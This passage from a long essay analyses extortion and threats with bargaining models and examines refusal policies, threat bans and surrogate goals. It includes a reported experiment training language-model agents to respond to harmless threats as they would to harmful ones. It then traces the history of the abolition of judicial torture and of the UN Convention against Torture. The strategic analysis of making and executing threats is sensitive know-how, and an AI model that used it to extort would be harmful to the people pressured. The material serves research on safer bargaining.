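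| Chance of failure | Alice's average result | Bob's average result | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 10% | 66.9 | 28.9 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 58.5 | 20.5 | 21 |
| 90% | 50.1 | 12.1 | 37.8 |

If the threat is to hurt 1,000 animals, a 10 percent chance that bargaining fails means 100 animals suffer on average. Even if bargaining failed nine times in ten, Alice would still do slightly better by making the threat than by leaving Bob alone, because she loses so little by carrying it out. The model leaves out other downsides for Alice, such as retaliation and the loss of future trade with Bob, which may be enough to deter her.

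### Why caring about suffering attracts threats

Suppose Alice threatens to make animals suffer, and Bob counts this as a loss of 40 only because he cares about them. If he didn't care, she would gain nothing from the threat. If he cared twice as much, she would gain 39. If he counted the harm as a loss of 102 or more, she could get all 50 of his points. Someone who gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering is in this last position.

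Forethought's essay, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, has a similar example in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals to get resources from Bob. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The essay adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

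Powerful people who share the target's values can help deter threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, points out that a threat is riskier to make if it would also harm others who can retaliate. A threat to torture kidnapped citizens might anger many governments, but a threat to make computer programs suffer might anger very few people. Campaigners could try to persuade more people to care about such programs, which would create more potential allies but also more people worth threatening.

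### The damage from executed threats

Forethought argues that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could outweigh much of the future's value. Suppose 99 percent of resources are spent well, with each percentage point producing one unit of good, and the other 1 percent is spent on carrying out threats. If that 1 percent does one unit of harm, the total is 99 − 1 = 98. If it does fifty units of harm, the total is 49, and if it does a thousand, the total is −901.

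Harm might count for this much because a moral view gives suffering extra weight, or because the same resources can produce much more suffering than happiness. The result also depends on whether a view caps how good the future can be, and on how it applies the cap. Suppose the cap is 100, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 200 of bad. Subtracting the bad before applying the cap leaves 800, so the future still scores 100. If the cap applies to the good alone, the future scores 100 − 200 = −100. The table gives Forethought's conclusions for several kinds of view, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

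| Moral view | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on the total, with bads not much weightier than goods | A mostly great future is likely |
| Ceiling on the total, with bads much weightier | A mostly great future is unlikely |
| Separate and equal limits on goods and bads | The future is worth nothing overall at best |
| Ceiling on goods but no limit on bads | The future is probably worse than nothing |
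| No ceiling, with bads much weightier | A mostly great future is unlikely |

On a strict suffering-focused view, no amount of good could make up for an executed threat that caused extreme suffering.

These conclusions depend on threats being common enough to matter, and Forethought doesn't estimate how likely that is. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the issue closely and that little has been published about it, partly because researchers worry that spreading their work could make threats more likely. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill argues that the prospect of moral agreement and trade makes the future's expected value comfortably more than 1 percent of its potential. But this estimate leaves out s-risks, and he calls that omission "a big caveat".

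### Refusing to pay

If Alice is certain that Bob will never pay, she has no reason to threaten him, so he keeps his 50 and nobody suffers. Refusing can also protect future victims, since each payment encourages other people to make threats.

The policy works only if Alice believes in it before she commits to her threat. Asking Bob for 19 is still worthwhile if she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he will pay, and stops being worthwhile only if she thinks he will refuse more than about 90 percent of the time. Occasional refusals may therefore do little to deter her, and the animals suffer each time Bob refuses.

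It is also unclear who would back down if each side could predict the other perfectly. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that Alice might foresee Bob's refusal and leave him alone, but that Bob might just as plausibly give in because he foresees that she will carry out the threat. If she binds herself to carry it out and he binds himself to refuse, each before learning of the other's commitment, she has to do the harm.

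People who care most about the victims may find it hardest to refuse. Once Alice has made her threat, giving up 19 saves Bob from a loss of 40. Governments face the same temptation when kidnappers demand ransom. According to the essay, all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay, but only the United States and Britain kept it.

Bob could instead threaten to retaliate. If he can commit to an act that would leave him worse off by 2 and Alice by 40, the disagreement point becomes 8 for each, and they are back to 50 each. But if bargaining fails, they now lose 84 between them instead of 42, and the animals suffer just as they would have before.

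### A ban on threats

Carrying out a threat wastes resources, so people who don't know whether they will make or receive threats should want a ban. Suppose Alice and Bob don't yet know which of them will be able to threaten the other, and bargaining has a 10 percent chance of failing. Each can expect an average of 47.9 without a ban, but keeps 50 with one.

If Alice and Bob already know that Alice will be the one making threats, she can expect 66.9 without a ban and will want at least 16.9 to agree to one. Bob would be willing to give her as much as 21.1. A deal would protect the animals, but Bob would still lose nearly as much as if he had given in to the threat. The best time to agree on a ban is therefore before anyone knows who will have the power to make threats. Even then, people may leave the work of setting it up to others.

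A ban also has to define what counts as a threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on what one takes as the default. Similarly, campaigners threaten a supermarket with bad publicity over caged eggs because the supermarket cares about its reputation. A ban on all such pressure would take away the tactic that has done the most for hens.

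It might be easier to ban the suffering itself. Althaus and colleagues proposed a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering, which would make it illegal to carry out the worst threats. Nobody would have to prove that the person making the threat was trying to extort money, or agree on what the default was.

### Enforcing the ban

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that prosecution and other retaliation may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. Its author thinks keeping everyone vulnerable enough for punishment to deter them from making threats could help. As with the contracts discussed earlier, someone would have to be able to punish even the most powerful party.

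Forethought also doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would be stable. A group that expects to gain from threats has reason to oppose the system from the start, and a group that becomes stronger later has reason to leave. If the parties use AI to enforce agreements, they could design it to uphold promises but refuse to enforce threats. However, this wouldn't stop a group from building another AI to carry out its threats.

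### Redirecting threats to harmless targets

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of the agent's original goals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of an agent that decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Anyone who wants to extort money from this agent can threaten to make the sphere. If bargaining fails, the extorter makes the sphere and nobody suffers.

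Suppose Bob has an AI agent negotiate for him, and the agent treats the sphere as a loss of 40. Making the sphere would cost Alice 2. Her bargaining power is the same as before, so Bob still pays 19 when they agree. But if negotiations have a 10 percent chance of failing, Bob's average outcome, measured by his original values, rises from 28.9 to 32.9, because a sphere does him no real harm. Alice's average stays at 66.9. Surrogate goals therefore do more to protect the victims than to save Bob money.

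Alice has to believe that the agent cares about spheres, and threatening to make one has to be at least as attractive to her as threatening the animals. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also by Baumann, explains why this is difficult. People often infer what others value from what they do, so an agent that never spends anything on preventing spheres will seem not to care about them. But any money it does spend on this is wasted. Bob also doesn't know exactly how hard each threat would be for Alice to carry out. He could make the sphere an easier target to be safe, but she might then be able to demand more.

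Surrogate goals may also fail when a threat has several targets. If ten groups care about the same animals, a threat to the animals pressures all ten, while a threat to make Bob's sphere pressures only him. Alice might therefore still prefer to threaten the animals. The groups could coordinate their surrogate goals, but Baumann thinks this would be hard, and some groups might do better by choosing a different goal from the others.

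Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions.

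Simply telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A better method had the model detect the harmless threat, translate it into the matching harmful one and then respond to the translation without seeing the original. Further training also worked well but had more side effects. When nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' decisions about burning money by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the translation method.

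The experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and much simpler situations than a real negotiation. Each harmful threat had an obvious harmless counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. The experiments also tested only how the target responds, not whether someone who had a choice would threaten to burn money instead of spreading rumours, which must happen for surrogate goals to protect anyone.

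Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the rules that leaves nobody worse off however the parties then choose to bargain. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies versions in which the parties make binding commitments together before they bargain. One of its examples is based on Chicken, a game in which two players each decide whether to dare or swerve. The numbers in the example are each player's score.

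| | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The new scores are the old ones halved, plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should play the same way. Neither can end up worse off, so they can accept the change even if each expects the other to swerve. But they need a way to bind themselves to it, and rivals often lack one.

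This doesn't necessarily eliminate the worst outcome. To get −2 each when both dare, the players commit to a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the original crash and a 7 in 12 chance of the result of both swerving. If the crash stands for an executed threat, its victims would still suffer whenever the lottery produced it. If the players could also commit to destroying some of their own money, they could get the same scores without a crash by both swerving and then destroying 5 each. Both versions would suit the players equally well.

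## The abolition of judicial torture and the international ban

We can test the argument that bargaining among diverse values would rule out extreme suffering with little sacrifice against two historical bans on torture. Between 1740 and 1789, several European states abolished judicial torture, in which courts had suspects tortured to make them confess or name accomplices. In 1984, the United Nations adopted a treaty against torture by officials, and most countries have since joined it.

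Each ban could have come from bargaining, from torture becoming easier to give up, or from changed values. If it came from bargaining, the side that gave up torture should have received something in return. If torture had become easier to give up, courts and police should have been using it less before the ban and had little trouble doing without it afterwards. If values had changed, people should have wanted a ban even where torture was still useful.

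### Why courts needed confessions

Medieval courts often settled doubtful cases by ordeal. A suspect might have to carry a hot iron, and the court would treat the state of the burn as God's verdict. The Catholic Church turned against ordeals at the Fourth Lateran Council in 1215, and courts in much of Europe adopted rules of proof drawn from Roman and canon (church) law. To convict someone of a serious crime, a judge now needed either two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a confession, no matter how strong the circumstantial evidence was.

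Suppose two neighbours see a man run out of a house with a bloody knife, and then find the owner dead inside. Under the old European rules of proof, the judge couldn't convict the man unless he confessed, because neither neighbour saw the stabbing. These rules were meant to protect innocent people. In a passage quoted by Friedman, in *The Origin of the Law of Torture*, the legal historian John Langbein argues that they set the standard too high. Courts could convict only people who committed crimes openly or were sorry enough to confess, so they used torture to get confessions from other suspects.

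Judges generally needed some evidence, known as "half proof", before they could order torture. Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, adds that many of Europe's best legal minds worked on rules to restrain overzealous or sadistic judges. Judicial torture was therefore mostly instrumental cruelty, a means of getting convictions. A judge who could convict without it would lose little by giving it up.

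### From Prussia to France

| State | Year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1740 and 1754 | Frederick the Great restricts judicial torture, then abolishes it |
| Sweden | 1772 | Abolition |
| Austria and Bohemia | 1776 | Abolition |
| France | 1780 | End of torture to obtain confessions |
| France | 1788 | Provisional end of torture to obtain accomplices' names |
| France | 1789 | End of all judicial torture |

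Most of these dates are from Hunt. *German History in Documents and Images* also lists the Prussian measure of 1740 and dates the Austrian abolition to 1777.

None of these changes looks like a bargain. In every case but the last, a monarch made the decision, and neither the suspects nor the reformers had to give the courts anything in exchange. The remaining explanations are that giving up torture became less of a sacrifice and that values changed.

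### Whether torture had become unnecessary

Historians traditionally credited the abolition of judicial torture to Enlightenment writers, above all Voltaire and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria. Langbein called this a "fairy tale" in 1977. His alternative, as Pihlajamäki (2007) summarises it in *The Painful Question*, is that courts had begun to punish serious crimes with milder penalties such as forced labour, transportation and imprisonment, which they could impose without a confession if the other evidence was convincing. A man found with a bloody knife might escape execution but spend years at forced labour. Torture remained legal, but courts in the major European countries had been using it less since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

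Suppose a court believes 100 suspects are guilty. Under the old rules, it can punish 30 of them without torture and 60 with it, so giving up torture would mean letting 30 more go. Once the court can send people to forced labour on strong evidence, it can punish 55 without torture, so giving up torture would mean letting only 5 more go. If this is roughly what happened, judicial torture is a good example of a cruelty that ended because giving it up no longer required much sacrifice.

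It would also show that easily adopted substitutes for torture can harm people too. A suspect who endured torture without confessing might go free under the old rules, but under the new ones a court could punish him without a confession, on evidence that wouldn't previously have convicted him.

The countries in the table support Langbein to different degrees, Sweden most strongly. Pihlajamäki examined about 2,000 criminal cases from lower courts in Finland, then part of Sweden, and found none in which judges had used even "hard prison", a harsh form of confinement meant to produce a confession. The Swedish code of 1734 had already banned torture for that purpose, though it allowed judges to try hard prison in serious cases, so abolition in 1772 can't have deprived the courts of much.

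Austria is a less clear case. Its criminal code of 1769 let judges impose a lesser punishment when they had strong evidence but no confession, which is the substitute Langbein describes, but it also set out in detail how to torture suspects. Austria kept torture until later in the 1770s, when the jurist Joseph von Sonnenfels helped get it abolished. Having a substitute that gave up little may have made his task easier, but someone still had to argue for using it.

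After Frederick restricted torture in Prussia in 1740, judges complained that full proof was harder to obtain. His courts still had a use for torture, so the restriction can't be explained solely by torture having become easy to give up. Beccaria's influence can't explain it either, since his book came out 24 years later.

### Calas, Voltaire and Beccaria

Hunt puts more weight on a change in moral feeling, which she thinks happened mainly between the 1760s and the 1780s. In 1762, a court in Toulouse convicted Jean Calas, a Protestant, of murdering his son to stop him from becoming a Catholic. The son had probably killed himself. Officials forced water down Calas's throat to make him name accomplices, and an executioner then broke his bones with an iron bar and left him in agony for two hours before strangling him.

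Voltaire took up the case and eventually helped to clear the family, but at first he objected to the judges' religious bigotry and not to the torture. Lawyers who defended Calas even relied on the logic of torture, arguing that he must have been innocent because he hadn't confessed under it. Voltaire first denounced judicial torture in 1766, two years after Beccaria published his *Essay on Crimes and Punishments*. French opinion moved quickly after that. Five new books calling for reform of the criminal law appeared in the second half of the 1760s, and thirty-nine in the 1780s.

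Hunt argues that judicial torture was abolished because people had come to see the body as belonging to the individual, so a court could no longer sacrifice it for the good of the community. Some of her evidence is indirect. For example, Parisians increasingly had separate bedrooms, and opera audiences began to listen in silence. Such habits may have gone along with a new respect for other people's bodies, but Hunt acknowledges that the judges who defended torture probably shared them.

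Many of the arguments against torture were about whether it worked. Beccaria warned that "the robust will escape, and the feeble be condemned". Voltaire pointed out that other countries had abolished torture successfully, and thought this settled the matter. But the French jurist Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans claimed that for every innocent person convicted because of torture, there were a million guilty people who could never have been convicted without it. If Langbein is right, Muyart greatly overestimated what France would lose. Reformers could therefore make abolition seem less harmful just by correcting such mistakes, without changing anyone's values.

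The theory that France abolished torture because it became easier to do without works best for torture used to get confessions, which was also the first kind that France gave up. French appeal courts had increasingly prevented it since about 1750. The Toulouse appeal court refused to allow Calas to be tortured before his conviction, though it had him tortured afterwards. But new rules of evidence don't explain why France also stopped torturing convicts to get the names of their accomplices.

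They explain even less about punishment. Between 1760 and 1762, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence imposed 53 death sentences, nearly half of them by breaking on the wheel. These people had already been tried, so their pain wasn't needed as evidence. In 1792, France introduced the guillotine, which was supposed to make every execution as painless as possible. The state still killed people it thought deserved to die but no longer tried to make them suffer, which suggests that ideas about what criminals deserved had changed.

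Judicial torture was probably abolished both because courts came to need it less and because values changed. People find it easier to regard a practice as intolerable when their own courts hardly need it. In the late seventeenth century, Swedish kings were already telling courts that it was better to leave suspects to God's judgment than to torment innocent people. Swedish courts rarely tortured anyone by then, so the kings gave up little by taking this position.

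### From Amnesty's campaign to a treaty

Abolition in the courts didn't end torture by police and soldiers, who often wanted information or obedience rather than legal proof. In December 1972, the human rights organisation Amnesty International launched a worldwide campaign against torture. It published a survey of torture around the world and collected more than a million signatures on a petition to the UN. The campaign became more urgent after the September 1973 military coup in Chile, where the new regime tortured thousands of people.

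In December 1975, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against torture. It wasn't legally binding, and two years later the Assembly asked for a treaty. Sweden submitted a draft in 1978, and the Assembly adopted the final text, the Convention against Torture, on 10 December 1984. It came into force in June 1987.

The Convention defines torture as severe physical or mental pain inflicted on purpose, for reasons such as getting a confession, punishing or intimidating someone. A public official must be responsible for it or at least acquiesce in it, so the treaty doesn't cover a private sadist acting alone. It also doesn't protect animals.

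Within these limits the ban is absolute. Governments can't use war, political instability or any other emergency as a justification, and a torturer can't plead that he was following orders. Countries that join must make torture a crime, teach their police about the ban and give victims a right to compensation. Like the sacred prohibitions discussed earlier, it doesn't let a government argue that torture would be worth it in a particular case.

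Enforcement is much weaker, and governments clearly did bargain over it. The Convention set up a committee of ten experts to examine countries' reports. The Soviet Union and its allies objected to letting the committee investigate on its own initiative, and in the final negotiations the other governments agreed that countries could opt out of such investigations. The committee can hear complaints from other governments only against countries that have accepted Article 21, and complaints from individuals only against those that have accepted Article 22. Governments could thus agree on an absolute ban partly because each could decide how much outside monitoring to accept.

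### The exemption for lawful sanctions

The Convention's definition of torture excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions or is inherent in them. Some such exemption was probably unavoidable. States deliberately punish people with prison, which makes many of them suffer severely, so without an exemption a prisoner could argue that any long sentence was torture.

But if "lawful" means permitted by a country's own law, a government can exempt flogging or amputation by legalising it. On this reading, the treaty would have forbidden the French courts from torturing Calas to get names, but not from breaking him on the wheel.

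The 1975 declaration exempted lawful sanctions only to the extent that they were consistent with the UN's minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, which ban corporal punishment for offences against prison discipline. The Convention dropped this condition, which made it easier for countries with harsh corporal punishments to join, including some that based their punishments on Islamic law. The change was in effect a concession to punitive values, whether or not all the drafters intended one. Another reason for it was that the minimum rules weren't binding, and some governments didn't want a treaty to turn them into law.

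The Convention's exemption for lawful sanctions may be a smaller concession than it looks. Another article requires countries to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and punishment even when it isn't torture, and that article has no such exemption. In 1997 Nigel Rodley, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, argued that the exemption covers only penalties that the international community widely accepts, such as imprisonment, but governments that flog people disagree.

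Where the exemption does protect such punishments, the cruelty is the kind hardest to bargain away, because the punishers want the suffering itself. The robotics company in Tomasik's example similarly kept the uses of its algorithm that it valued most.

### Torture in countries that have joined

Hathaway (2002) compared countries that had ratified the Convention (formally accepted it as binding) with countries that hadn't. She and her assistants used the US State Department's human rights reports for 1985 to 1998 to score each country in each year from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture). She excluded punishments that were legal in the country concerned, such as flogging under Islamic law.

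| Average torture score | Had joined | Had not joined |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention, all countries | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| UN Convention, full democracies only | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Article 21 of the UN Convention | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| American regional torture convention | 3.26 | 2.96 |

The difference in the first row is tiny. In a later article, Hathaway called the two groups' practices "nearly impossible to distinguish" and named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the members with documented records of horrific abuse. Countries that had accepted Article 21 had a much better average, but governments that rarely torture are probably the most willing to let other countries complain about them.

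After accounting for other differences between countries, Hathaway found that those that had ratified the Convention went on to have more torture. She warned that this didn't show that the treaty caused the torture, because whatever led governments to join might also have led them to torture.

*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that in an average year between 1987 and 2004, 83 percent of states violated the Convention's standards and 42 percent did so systematically. Among democracies, the figures were 77 and 30 percent. Of the states that ratified the Convention, 81 percent violated it in the same year.

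### Why dictatorships join

Democracies that don't torture have a clear reason to join the treaty, because they give up very little by doing so. Among dictatorships, however, the ones that torture are more likely to join. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, studied how often dictatorships ratified between 1985 and 1996. By one of his two measures of torture, those that tortured frequently ratified at a rate of 5.8 percent a year and those that tortured occasionally at 3.4 percent, while none ratified in a year when it didn't torture.

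Vreeland's explanation is that some dictators tolerate opposition parties. A regime that bans all opposition may have few defectors to punish, as Kalyvas found for armed groups in areas they fully control. Once it allows other parties, more people test how much dissent it will accept, and it tortures more of them. In Cameroon, the average score on Hathaway's scale rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after Paul Biya's government legalised other parties. Legal parties can also offer a dictator their support in return for concessions, and joining the Convention is a minor one. Benin, Chad, Malawi and Nepal all joined within a few years of legalising other parties.

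This is the closest thing to a bargain in the history of the ban. People at risk of torture had something the ruler wanted, and in exchange he gave them mostly a signature. Of 122 dictatorships that existed at some point between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified the Convention, but only five accepted both Articles 21 and 22.

Leaders whose governments sign the Convention against Torture can later face legal consequences under it. General Augusto Pinochet's regime in Chile signed the Convention in 1987 and ratified it the following year. A decade later, after he had left power, British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant, and the British courts relied on the Convention when they allowed his extradition to proceed. He eventually returned to Chile because of his health.

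Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) also report that regimes with a record of abuse are more likely to join human rights treaties, and that joining has at best a small effect on how autocracies behave. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, published a year earlier, they suggested that dictators sign to threaten their opponents. A dictator who signs and goes on torturing is in more danger of prosecution if he loses power. By accepting this risk, he shows his opponents that he will do whatever it takes to stay in office, and some of them give up. The threat is believable only because the treaty might one day be enforced against him.

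They found that dictatorships that had signed lasted longer and faced less opposition, as their theory predicts. But Vreeland's theory could also explain the longer survival, since a dictator who wins over the legal parties should be harder to remove. The two theories differ most on what the opposition thinks of the signature, which is hard to measure in a country where people are afraid to speak.

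Researchers looked for evidence that rewards such as aid, trade agreements and investment agreements had led governments to ratify human rights treaties, and found none. Some new democracies may have joined to make it harder for a future dictator to bring torture back. If so, their leaders accepted limits on themselves and their successors without being paid to do so.

There is some evidence that the Convention improves behaviour under leaders who are secure in office and so have more to fear from a court than from a revolt. It seems to have no such effect under insecure leaders, who would risk the most by giving up terror. Premise 1, that prevention takes little away from other values, therefore seems much more plausible for signing the Convention than for obeying it.

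### Changing standards

The finding that the Convention made little difference depends on comparing reports from different years. Suppose police in one country beat 100 prisoners every year. In 1980, human rights monitors learn of 20 cases and describe beatings as occasional. By 2000, they have better contacts, learn of 80 cases and describe beatings as frequent, so the country's score gets worse even though its police haven't changed.

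The political scientist Christopher Fariss tried to correct for this in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). He combined scores based on yearly reports with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers can revise as new evidence emerges. His statistical model assumed that the standard for the event records had stayed the same, but allowed the standard for the yearly reports to become stricter. By this measure, respect for human rights had improved since around 1980, and countries that had ratified the Convention treated people better than those that hadn't.

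This makes the treaty's record look less discouraging, but it doesn't show that joining caused the improvement. The correction also relies heavily on killings to estimate how the reporting of other abuses has changed. If governments killed fewer people but tortured as many as before, the model could wrongly show a decline in torture. Torture methods that leave no marks would make this error harder to notice.

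The Convention had 124 parties in 2001 and now has more than 170, out of 193 UN member states. Torture is still widespread among them. Amnesty received reports of torture or other ill-treatment by officials in 141 countries between January 2009 and May 2013, though one case was enough for a country to be counted. In 2024, UN monitors said that about 95 percent of the released Ukrainian prisoners of war they had interviewed described torture in Russian captivity. Russia has been a party to the Convention since 1987, when it was part of the Soviet Union.
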